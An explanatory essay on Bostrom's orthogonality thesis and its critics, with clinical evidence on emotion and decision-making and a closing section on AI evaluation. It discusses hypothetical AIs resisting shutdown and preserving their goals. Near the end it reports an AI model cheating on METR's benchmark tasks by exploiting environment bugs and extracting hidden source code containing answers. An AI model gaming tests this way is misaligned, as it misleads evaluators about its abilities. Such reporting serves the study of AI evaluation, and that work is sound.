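In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He pictured intelligence and goals as two perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at each point. He used "intelligence" to mean only skill at working out how to reach a goal.

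Nick Bostrom's best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might master metallurgy, finance and human psychology to get more steel and keep people from interfering. Eventually it might turn the whole planet, including the people, into paperclips. Hardly anyone would think this goal worth having, but the maximiser has made no mistake if intelligence is skill at finding means to a goal.

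The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system could not store a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the leap from this possibility to much stronger claims about how likely hostile AI is.

Bostrom wrote about intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers think rationality requires more than intelligence does. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on future Tuesdays. The man would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning,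 for example by comparing every surgeon in the country to find one who operates on Tuesdays.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine how the thesis figures in a common argument that AI might wipe out humanity. They reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
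2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Premise 1 is about general intelligence, the kind people have, at a level far above theirs in nearly every domain. Premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, skill at finding means to a given goal. The conclusion follows only if both premises use the word in the same sense, so they try each sense in turn.

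If both premises are about general intelligence, premise 2 looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up. Someone brought up to spend her life counting grains of sand could come to wonder why she was doing it. An AI that far surpassed people at nearly everything should also be able to question its goals.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, premise 1 is doubtful. Programs already play chess and Go better than any person, but they are not dangerous, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, imagined a more dangerous chess computer, which infers that it needs electricity to play well and might kill everyone to secure the supply. Müller and Cannon reply that looking beyond the immediate task like this is typical of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for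 good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon's main illustration is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary Go program with superhuman instrumental intelligence. On the usual view, it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or even conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. But it supposedly could not think that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this line is arbitrary, and ask why a system that can realise so much would not also realise that its goals need examining.

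The goal itself gives a reason to draw the line roughly there. Electricity affects who wins at Go but honour does not, just as a horse's allergy affects who wins a race but its name does not. The example of the general also fits this explanation, because she gives up the battle for the sake of the war and doesn't need to ask whether the war is just.

Some of the thoughts that Müller and Cannon list as inaccessible to AlphaGo+++ would be useful to it. One is that dominating the world would involve suppressing other people and might make them suffer. A system planning to do this would need to know that, because people who suffer tend to resist. Another is that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. Any planner has reason to agree, since inconsistent goals would lead it to undo its own work. So even a purely instrumental reasoner would have to understand a good deal about ethics,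 though that understanding might not change its goals.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks it would not, at least in most cases. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. Even moral reasoning can serve a bad goal, as when a fraudster studies what her victims consider fair. On this view, general intelligence is instrumental intelligence that works in every domain.

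Häggström accepts that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a criterion for comparing the two goals, and because it has not yet changed its goal, the criterion is still the number of paperclips. It will therefore switch only if

E(paperclips | switch) > E(paperclips | keep)

where E is the number it expects on average, given that choice. If it expects a million paperclips from keeping its goal and a thousand from switching, it keeps its goal. The number of species it would save has no effect on the comparison.

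There are exceptions, in which an agent serves its current goals by changing them. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser switches because that leads to more paperclips. In Bostrom's example, an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others who can inspect its goals will trust it enough to trade with it.

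*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes the related claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. Suppose the maximiser drops its goal on Tuesday. It was still making paperclips on Monday, and it no longer has that goal on Wednesday, so it doesn't neglect a goal it has on either day. One could object that on Monday it neglected an obvious means to its goal, which was to make sure it would still be making paperclips on Wednesday. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that dropping a goal need not be irrational. A system that chooses whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips would still have no reason to drop its goal in ordinary cases.

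Häggström's answer about AlphaGo+++ depends on two senses of "accessible". A proposition is weakly accessible to a system that can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible to a system that can also conclude that it is. Any proposition that people can consider is weakly accessible to a superintelligent AI. But greater intelligence can make a proposition less strongly accessible, because intelligence includes avoiding false conclusions. For example, a more intelligent system is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

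Müller and Cannon's list includes the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. Häggström argues that this is false for AlphaGo+++. Its only goal is to win at Go, so an act has negative utility only if it reduces the number of wins. If killing everyone leaves that number unchanged, its utility is exactly zero. The thought could instead mean that killing everyone would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. Häggström agrees that the AI might well work this out, but expects it not to care. Similarly, an atheist can become an expert on what a religious law forbids without feeling any duty to obey it.

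Müller and Cannon can still point out that people revise their goals after reflection. Häggström suggests that this may be a symptom of confusion, since people lack clear insight into their final goals and try out various goals until one suits them. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, offers two other explanations. The first is that people's final goals are basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is hard to believe, since it implies that a chemist who gives up a good salary because her product harms people has only found a new way to satisfy such drives. The second, more plausible explanation is that people and AI systems are so different that reasoning might shape final goals in people but not in machines.

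### What the reply assumes about morality

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did switch, its final goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to maximise them. In his reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström admits that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal, which Lindenfors was questioning.

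Häggström says most of his reasoning about goal change would fail if three claims about morality were all true. Moral realism holds that there are objective moral truths. In the strong forms he needs, moral cognitivism holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these truths, and moral internalism holds that any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If it is true, a sufficiently intelligent AI built to make as many paperclips as possible would stop killing people once it learned that killing them is wrong, even if it then made fewer paperclips.

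His reply therefore works only if at least one of the three claims is false. Moral realism could still be true, since objective moral truths would not affect the maximiser if it could know them without being motivated by them. Häggström doubts that all three claims are true but does not rule it out.

Specialists in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what morality is, disagree about these claims. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41% towards internalism. These figures don't show how many accept both, and Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also hold a weaker view than Häggström's argument needs. Some say that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. Others say that stronger desires can override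 the motivation, so a maximiser could feel slightly reluctant to kill and still do it.

Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence behave well. He considers amoralists, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but is never moved to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such people exist, but say the professor is not sincerely judging anything to be wrong, because she lacks the concept or is only using the word as others do. They would have to say the same about an AI that declared killing wrong and went on turning people into paperclips, so their theory would change only how they describe the AI.

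A moral realist could answer that this AI fails to grasp a truth that ordinary people grasp, so it does not surpass them in every domain. Bostrom had already allowed that an agent might have impeccable instrumental rationality and still lack some faculty needed to fully comprehend moral facts. The objection doesn't refute his thesis, because he doesn't count that faculty as part of intelligence.

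### Definitions that count the judgement of ends

Others think a definition of intelligence should include this judgement. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) use the name "instrumentality thesis" for the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. They suggest that the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing could also be a form of intelligence. An agent with this ability could judge the tasks people give it and refuse some. They argue that the choice between the two conceptions is a choice of values, because the instrumentality thesis supports the development of machines that optimise their designers' goals and can't question them.

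This is a good reason to think about which machines to build, but it doesn't settle what "intelligence" should mean. An engineer could want machines that object to bad orders without calling that ability intelligence. Another could accept the broader definition and decide that machines with that ability are too dangerous to build.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also draw on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought of democracy as intelligence that a society exercises together. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson developed this idea with a study of community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but some groups allowed only one member per household, usually a man, or met when women had housework to do. Such a group might efficiently pursue a plan that most users of the forest would reject, and would be unlikely to find this out without the women there.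 The example supports including people in decisions about goals, although the women could also have contributed information about the forest that would have helped the group even if its goal had stayed the same.

Some definitions of intelligence start from norms. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe Attard-Frost's account of intelligence as "value-laden cognitive performance", in which agents, their environments and those who measure them jointly determine what counts as performing well. This supports the measurement claim, but it does not require the agent to judge which goals are worth having. One could also define intelligence as extending examples of right action to new situations, much as judges extend precedents to new cases. A system that did this would need no fixed final goal, but somebody would have to choose the examples, and a system given examples of successful burglaries would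 learn to commit burglary.

In *Intelligence Reconsidered*, Rao (2017) defines intelligence as the ability to think interesting thoughts, and argues that people think mainly because they enjoy it. He contrasts people with the sea squirt, which uses its brain to find a rock to settle on and then eats the brain. Bostrom mentions the same animal to show that an agent may have no use for more intelligence than its goals require. Rao thinks that AI researchers overlook enjoyment because they picture every mind as working towards some result, as the paperclip maximiser does.

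Thinking for pleasure gives a system a final goal, and perhaps a stake if it really enjoys anything. It does not make the system able to judge which goals are worth having, since someone could enjoy devising undetectable poisons. Rao also says that many people who are very good at thinking don't enjoy it. If so, his definition leaves out some people whom almost everyone would call intelligent.

### Wisdom

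People who prefer the narrower definition can reply that the ability to judge ends already has a name, which is wisdom. Aristotle drew a similar distinction in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He described cleverness as the ability to do whatever leads to a given aim, which is praiseworthy if the aim is noble and mere villainy if it is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but he thought that nobody could have it without being good. (He also wrote that virtue makes the aim right and practical wisdom the means to it, so scholars disagree about how far wisdom itself chooses ends.)

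Recent writing about AI also separates intelligence from judging which goals are worth having. Price and Vold, in *Living with artificial intelligence*, want machines to be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman", which would be redundant if being cognitively superhuman included being ethically so. Bostrom warned that a superintelligence need not share the values that people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence, humility and a taste for simple pleasures.

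One argument for leaving the choice of goals out of intelligence is that it lets people who disagree about goals agree about ability. Two historians can agree that a general was brilliant even if one thinks his cause was just and the other thinks it monstrous. If intelligence included choosing worthwhile goals, they would have to agree about his cause before they could agree on how intelligent he was. The existence of a separate word, "wisdom", is a weaker argument, because "memory" is a separate word too and many psychologists count memory as part of intelligence.

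The narrower definition also has a disadvantage. In ordinary speech, "superintelligent" can suggest a being that knows best about everything, so someone who hears that a machine has surpassed people in intelligence may trust it to choose goals as well as means. Keeping the word "wisdom" for judging goals prevents this mistake only if people remember that a high score for intelligence is not evidence of wisdom.

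### Whether better reasoning changes final goals

*Arguing orthogonality, published form*, which defends Bostrom's thesis, concedes that "intelligence" has too many connotations and suggests "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" instead. This change removes the verbal part of the dispute. Müller and Cannon already accept that instrumental intelligence can be combined with any goal, and Häggström already accepts that a superintelligent AI could reason about ethics. But no definition can settle their remaining disagreement, which is about whether a system that becomes much better at predicting, planning and reasoning will tend to change its final goals.

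One argument that intelligence will tend to lead to better goals is that intelligent people should be better at moral reasoning, just as they are at other reasoning. Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, although Werner Heisenberg may have been an exception. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, Nobel laureates in physics and committed Nazis, are clearer exceptions. Even if the pattern is real, it is a pattern among people, nearly all of whom start with some concern for others. Reasoning may have helped them see what that concern required without creating it, and a paperclip maximiser would have no such concern to start with.

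Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider several ways intelligence might lead to better behaviour. A system might treat people well because doing so serves its other goals, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge these routes insufficient, or unlikely to work unless designers deliberately prepare for them. Good behaviour that serves another goal can end when it stops being useful. A system that needs human steelworkers to achieve its goal has a reason to keep them healthy, but loses that reason once robots can do the work.

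Dung's own argument draws on reinforcement learning, which he says can make systems very good at maximising almost any reward that designers choose, however pointless, as long as the reward is not too rare. If the reward determines a system's final goal, then current methods already let goals and ability vary independently. Dung leaves open whether this would hold for a system that could solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. Perhaps only some rewards can produce such broad abilities. If so, effectiveness would depend on having certain goals, but those goals need not be good ones.

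Other possibilities lie between Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and the Moral Realism Tall Order. Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, pictures a reflective system's goal as a point that moves as the system revises it. The point could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, and only on the goal that objective morality prescribes if the Tall Order is right. But it might instead settle on one of several goals, depending on where it started. Reflection would then change systems' goals without making them all the same, and an AI that started out valuing paperclips might end up with a quite different goal from one that started out valuing people.

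The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other. If they do, an artificial system with high general intelligence might respond to ethical considerations by default, and removing that responsiveness might make it worse at solving problems. Dung replies that a system can understand morality perfectly without wanting to act on it. That is enough to defend the bare possibility of a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, but Railton's hypothesis is about which abilities normally develop together. He supports it partly with studies of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, so it depends on evidence about whether people can lose moral concern and still reason well.

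## Clinical cases and experiments with people

Railton's hypothesis predicts that people who stop responding to what matters will also get worse at solving problems. Nobody has described a person who reasons perfectly and cares about nothing, so no single case can settle whether he is right. But some people keep very high test scores after brain damage that dulls their feelings, and a few people are born unable to feel pain. Psychologists have also used payment to make people care more about an intelligence test.

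### Patient EVR

The patient neurologists call EVR was a successful accountant, a happily married father of two and a leader in his community, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* In his mid-thirties he had an operation to remove a large brain tumour, in which he lost the underside and the lower inner surface of both frontal lobes, an area that roughly matches the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio reported that his behaviour had changed profoundly and stayed that way for eight years.

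EVR went into a risky business with a man of doubtful reputation and lost everything. He drifted through several jobs and went through two divorces in two years. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* mentions that he could take two hours or more to decide on a restaurant. Eslinger and Damasio described him comparing menus, seating plans and atmosphere, and driving to each restaurant to see how busy it was, without reaching a decision.

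None of this showed in his test scores. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* reports that his IQ after the operation was over 130, higher than that of about 98% of people. He also did well on tests of planning and mental control, such as naming as many words as possible that begin with a given letter. Because his measured intelligence was so high, some professionals who saw him thought he was faking his problems.

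In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether the patient had forgotten how social life works. They asked him to think of ways out of awkward situations, predict how scenes would continue, and discuss moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug that could save his dying wife. He did as well as healthy people or better. According to *Changes in Cognition and Decision Making Capacity Following Brain Tumour Resection*, he could consider future consequences and predict likely outcomes but had difficulty choosing an option or carrying it out.

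EVR could still do the predicting part of consequence-tracking, at least in an office, but he had lost much of his ability to use his predictions to choose. This is strong evidence against equating intelligence with test scores, but much weaker evidence against equating it with effectiveness, because EVR had become less effective too. McCarthy or Legg and Hutter could say that his intelligence had fallen and that the tests had failed to detect it. To challenge their view, a critic would need to find someone who cares about nothing and still reaches goals across the whole of life, or someone who reaches such goals but seems unintelligent.

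Groups of patients show a pattern similar to EVR's. *The Cognitive and Behavioral Effects of Meningioma Lesions* compared people who had his type of tumour in the ventromedial area with people who had it elsewhere. Everyday functioning declined after surgery in both groups, but more in the ventromedial group, who also did worse at a gambling game designed to test decisions. The groups did not differ in intellect, memory, language or perception.

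### Why he could not decide

Ilya Sutskever's explanation is that patients like EVR deliberate endlessly because nothing matters to them. This fits EVR's trouble choosing restaurants, but not his business partnership, which he rushed into against advice, or his second marriage, which followed soon after the first ended. EVR failed to match the effort he put into a decision to its importance. Losing a sense of what matters could cause this, but so could lacking a good rule for when to stop thinking.

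*The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* suggests another possible reason why some patients struggle with everyday tasks. Many of these tasks are ill structured, without the clear rules and requirements of tests in an office. In a case published in 2000, Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman asked an experienced architect with damage mainly to the right prefrontal cortex to redesign their laboratory space. They gave the same job to another architect. The patient still knew a great deal about architecture and remarked that the problem was simple, but he spent most of the two-hour session working out what the problem was and produced only a few erratic sketches at the end.

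His damage was in a different part of the frontal lobes from EVR's, and nothing in his case suggests that he had stopped caring about the result. An injury can therefore ruin performance on Herbert Simon's ill-structured problems while leaving concern intact. If the dependence argument is right, people without concern will fail at such problems. EVR did, but so do people who have lost something other than concern.

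### The Iowa Gambling Task

In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task, to reproduce these patients' difficulties in a laboratory. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over cards one at a time from four decks. The player wins money on every card but also loses money on some. The game ends after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know this in advance.

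| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B look better because they pay twice as much per card, but anyone who keeps choosing them loses money. Healthy players tried all four decks and gradually moved to C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B.

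Bechara's group also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly under stress. *Impaired social response reversal* (2000) explains that healthy players showed a response just before they took a card from a bad deck, but the patients did not. The patients did respond after they had won or lost, so losing meant something to them, but they did not react to the prospect of losing.

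In a 1997 experiment with ten healthy people and six patients, the researchers stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten more, to ask the players what they thought was going on. The healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and their skin began to respond to those decks, before they could say which ones were bad. Seven of the ten eventually worked out how the game was arranged, and the other three chose well anyway. Three of the six patients also worked it out but kept choosing badly.

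The result from those three patients is the most interesting one for the meaning view, because they seem to have had the information and been unmoved by it. But there were only three of them, and someone who can explain the game may still not have an accurate estimate of each deck's value when choosing.

### Somatic markers

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). When something turns out badly, the body reacts, for example with a racing heart or a sinking stomach. The ventromedial cortex links this reaction to the kind of situation that produced it. When the person later considers a similar option, the brain revives the reaction, or an internal imitation of it, and the bad feeling counts against the option before detailed reasoning begins. This leaves fewer options to reason about.

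In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes an intelligent patient who was as cool and unemotional as one could imagine, but whose practical decisions were a succession of mistakes. The patient's knowledge, attention, memory, language and logic were all intact, but his ability to experience feelings was impaired. Damasio took this as a clue that feeling is part of how people reason. He argued that feelings lead people to the right range of possible decisions, and that people can then use logic to choose among them.

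Damasio also tells of a patient with ventromedial damage who drove to the laboratory over icy roads. Other drivers panicked when they skidded, but the patient calmly followed the correct procedure and arrived safely. The next day Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit. The same lack of feeling that had helped him on the ice now made it hard to choose, and he spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each date. When Damasio finally suggested one, he agreed at once.

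In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the evidence from the card game. They suspected that Bechara's broad questions had missed much of what healthy players knew. They repeated the game with 20 healthy people but asked more precise questions, such as how good each deck was on a scale from −10 to 10 and how much it would win or lose on average. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better. If people already know which decks are good by the time they choose well, an unconscious bodily signal isn't needed to explain their choices.

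Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in 2005 that the hypothesis had never required the signals to be unconscious. Its central claim is that emotional signals help people decide, with or without awareness. The researchers pointed again to patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose them. This is a fair defence, but it means giving up the most striking evidence for the hypothesis. If healthy players' bodies had warned them before they knew anything, their knowledge could not have caused the warning. When knowledge and bodily response occur together, the response may simply be what it feels like to expect a loss.

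The order of the cards raises another problem for the idea that these patients are indifferent to the future. The bad decks, A and B, begin with several wins and no losses, and the first $1,250 loss in deck B doesn't come until the ninth card. Players therefore learn to prefer these decks and then have to unlearn that preference. In a 2005 study, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah moved the losses nearer the top, and patients with ventromedial damage then played as well as healthy people. Their trouble with the original game may therefore have been in reversing a preference they had already learned. That is still a real handicap in life, for example when a charming business partner makes them money at first and later loses it.

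Some ventromedial patients even decide better than healthy people. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* tested 16 people with damage on one side of the medial prefrontal cortex, 33 healthy people, and MJ, a 59-year-old man who had rare damage to the ventromedial area on both sides. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win, then bet money on their choice. Healthy people let the size of their previous bet influence the next one, although it was irrelevant. The patients did this less, and MJ bet more strategically than the healthy group. Yet MJ's injury had caused personality disturbances serious enough to bring him to a clinic. Like EVR, he made good decisions in a well-defined task but had trouble in everyday life.

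It's easy to write a program that does well at the Iowa Gambling Task. The program could take ten cards from each deck and record the average result, which is −$25 a card for A and B and +$25 a card for C and D. It would break even over those 40 cards, then finish $1,500 ahead by spending the remaining 60 on C and D. The program has no body and no stake in the money. So even if the somatic marker hypothesis is right about people, it describes how human brains assign values to options, and other designs may do it differently. But the program's success doesn't refute the dependence claim, because someone specified in advance that there are four decks and that money is what counts. Nobody had specified the options or the goal for EVR when he was choosing whom to marry.

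### Losing moral concern

If Railton's hypothesis is right, people with psychopathic traits, such as showing little guilt or concern for others, should tend to have lower intelligence scores. In 2013 Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined results from 48 samples and found hardly any relationship. In 2010 Maaike Cima and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders and found that the offenders judged them much as other people do. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

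That is close to what Häggström expects of a superintelligent AI, and it is what Dung needs for his reply to Railton. But EVR's case is a reason not to rely on test scores here. Many psychopathic offenders act on impulse and damage their own prospects as well as other people's, so Railton could say that their problem-solving is impaired in ways the tests don't measure. Offenders in prison are a poor sample for deciding this, because psychopaths who plan well are less likely to be there.

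### People who cannot feel pain

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. One of them, Steven Pete, was 41 when MEL Magazine interviewed him for *What It's Like When Your Body Can't Feel Pain*. He had broken vertebrae, suffered bad burns and bitten off the tip of his tongue, all without feeling pain. But he can feel touch and emotional pain.

Sahil uses such people to illustrate how a very capable AI might fail to protect itself, in an argument that Abram Demski sets out in *What, if not agency?* (2025). Sahil says that people with this condition die younger because of akrasia, or weakness of will: they know they need to look after themselves but aren't moved to do it. Demski replies that missing information would explain the injuries equally well. People learn from pain that something is wrong, and someone who doesn't know that her ankle is broken will walk on it however much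 she cares about it. Demski is also unsure whether these people do die younger.

*Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* reports that in earlier studies of patients who can neither feel pain nor sweat properly, nearly 20% died before the age of three. But one of the main dangers for these children is overheating, which is caused by their inability to sweat rather than by weakness of will. Survival has improved with early diagnosis and constant monitoring, as one would expect if the children mainly need somebody to notice problems they can't feel. However, parents who monitor a child also act on what they find, so they supply motivation as well as information.

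Many of the injuries happen too early for akrasia to be a plausible explanation, because a toddler hasn't yet formed a plan to protect himself that he could fail to follow. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients* describes five people with one genetic form of the condition, three of whom had lost the tip of their tongue in childhood. A boy in *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion* was burned by hot liquid at 15 months, apparently without pain, and later fractured his skull several times by hitting his head. Such cases can't separate information from motivation either, because in a small child pain both signals the damage and makes him stop.

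Cases of adults are more informative. The pain researchers Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall described a Canadian student, Miss C., who was highly intelligent and had never felt pain. As a child she burned herself badly by kneeling on a hot radiator to look out of a window. Her joints and spine deteriorated because she did not shift her weight when she stood or turn over in her sleep, and she died at 29 of infections that her doctors could not control. Other people make these movements without deciding to. Her failure to turn over in her sleep was not weakness of will, and a sleeping person can't act on information in the ordinary sense. The automatic system that controls these movements was missing pain, or the signals that normally lead to it, and neither knowledge nor willpower could easily replace that system.

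The best evidence for Sahil's reading comes from people who lost feeling later in life. Leprosy can destroy the nerves in the hands and feet, and patients then injure themselves in much the same way. The surgeon Paul Brand and his team tried to create a substitute for pain by making gloves with pressure sensors that set off a sound or a light when the wearer gripped something dangerously hard. Patients now had the missing information, but they ignored it when they wanted to finish a job. The team then replaced the alarm with an electric shock to a part of the body that still had feeling. Patients disliked the shocks, so they switched the device off before doing anything that would trigger one.

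Brand's account isn't a controlled trial, and the sensors were unreliable, which gave patients another reason to ignore them. People with healthy nerves also disconnect smoke alarms that go off when they cook. Still, if patients had lacked only information, the first gloves should have helped much more than they did. Pain protects people partly because they can't easily ignore it or switch it off.

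In *When Pain Cannot Protect*, Rangith (2026) likewise treats pain as a deterrent. She describes a woman in her early twenties who had never felt pain and whose self-harm became severe. Someone who injures herself deliberately already knows she is causing injury. But this woman also had a personality disorder, and many people who feel pain normally harm themselves too, so we can't tell from her case how much difference the missing deterrent made.

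Pain asymbolia looks like the reverse condition. People with asymbolia, typically after damage to the insula, a part of the brain, can say that a pinprick hurts, but they don't pull away and may even smile. Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six such patients in 1988, some of whom also failed to react to threats. These patients have the information but lack the motivation to act on it, and the philosopher Colin Klein has suggested that they no longer care about their bodies. If so, they have lost concern for their own condition while still being able to think and talk. *Pain asymbolia is not pain* disputes such readings and argues that asymbolia is a symptom that accompanies several neuropsychiatric conditions, rather than a distinct syndrome. In that case, the patients may have other impairments that explain why they don't protect themselves.

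Demski is therefore right that missing information explains many of the injuries, and Sahil is right that supplying it may not be enough. Neither point shows that effectiveness requires a stake. Miss C. had as much at stake in her joints as anyone, since losing them was bad for her whether or not it hurt. She lacked a signal that tracked their condition and reliably changed what she did. Like the woman in Sahil's simulated bedroom, she could fail to protect something that mattered greatly to her.

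### Paying people to try harder

An intelligence test usually has few consequences for the people who take it, and some of them hardly try. In 2011 Angela Duckworth and colleagues collected experiments in which researchers randomly chose some participants to receive money, sweets or other rewards for doing well. Across 46 samples with 2,008 people, rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or 9.6 IQ points (one standard deviation is 15 points). The gain was 0.94 standard deviations (about 14 points) in samples whose starting scores were below average, and 0.26 (about 4 points) in samples that started above average.

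In the same paper, observers watched films of 251 boys taking an IQ test and rated their effort from signs such as boredom and rushing. The boys who tried harder scored better and tended to do better in later life. Once the researchers took effort into account, IQ still predicted how well the boys did at school, but it was weaker at predicting whether they found work or got criminal convictions. So a score may partly reflect how willing someone is to work at a dull task set by a stranger.

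The estimate of 9.6 points is probably too high. Some of the data came from Stephen Breuning, a psychologist who pleaded guilty in 1988 to fraud in his research on drug treatments. The effects he reported for rewards were among the largest in the collection. His conviction did not concern those experiments, but there is little reason to trust them. Many of the other studies were small, and small studies are more likely to be published when they find a large effect.

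Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac reported new studies in 2022, with more than 4,000 adult volunteers in all. Offering money for good performance raised scores by only about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 points. People who said they had tried harder scored higher, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of effort, because people who find the questions easy may also enjoy them and keep going. Both results may be right for the people they cover, since adults who volunteer have usually decided to make an effort already, whereas a bored child in a special class may be able to try much harder.

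Either figure means that how much people care about a test affects how well they do on it, but that most of the difference between high and low scores has other causes. No experiment of this kind compares people who care with people who don't care at all, since someone to whom nothing mattered would not have started the test. People need a reason to keep concentrating on number puzzles for an hour, because concentrating is tiring and they could be doing something else. A pocket calculator needs no incentive to be as accurate on its last sum as on its first.

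## What AI systems show

A language model needs no payment to keep working through a long test. Its score can still mislead, because the score depends on what the testers count as success and on the software that connects the model to the test. Results from 2025 and 2026 include clear examples of both problems. They also show how well systems with no obvious stake in the outcome can work out what is relevant without being told.

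### Scoring a model that cheats

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. Its researchers give the model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. They then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. For a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1, it gives 80% for half-hour tasks and 20% for eight-hour tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is not how long the model itself can run.

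When METR (2026) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the researchers scored cheating. They counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task did not allow. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The researchers detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model they had tested with the same agent software.

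| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

An invented example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people 20 hours, and it solves three without cheating, fails two and cheats on five. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, which suggests a horizon below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is probably well above 20 hours. Excluding the cheating gives a rate of 60%, but from only five tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating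 the horizon. METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement.

The gap between the lowest and highest figures supports the measurement claim. A company that wants working software will count an extracted answer as a failure, while a security team testing whether a model can get round restrictions might count the same behaviour as a success. They could not work out which score to use by watching the model for longer.

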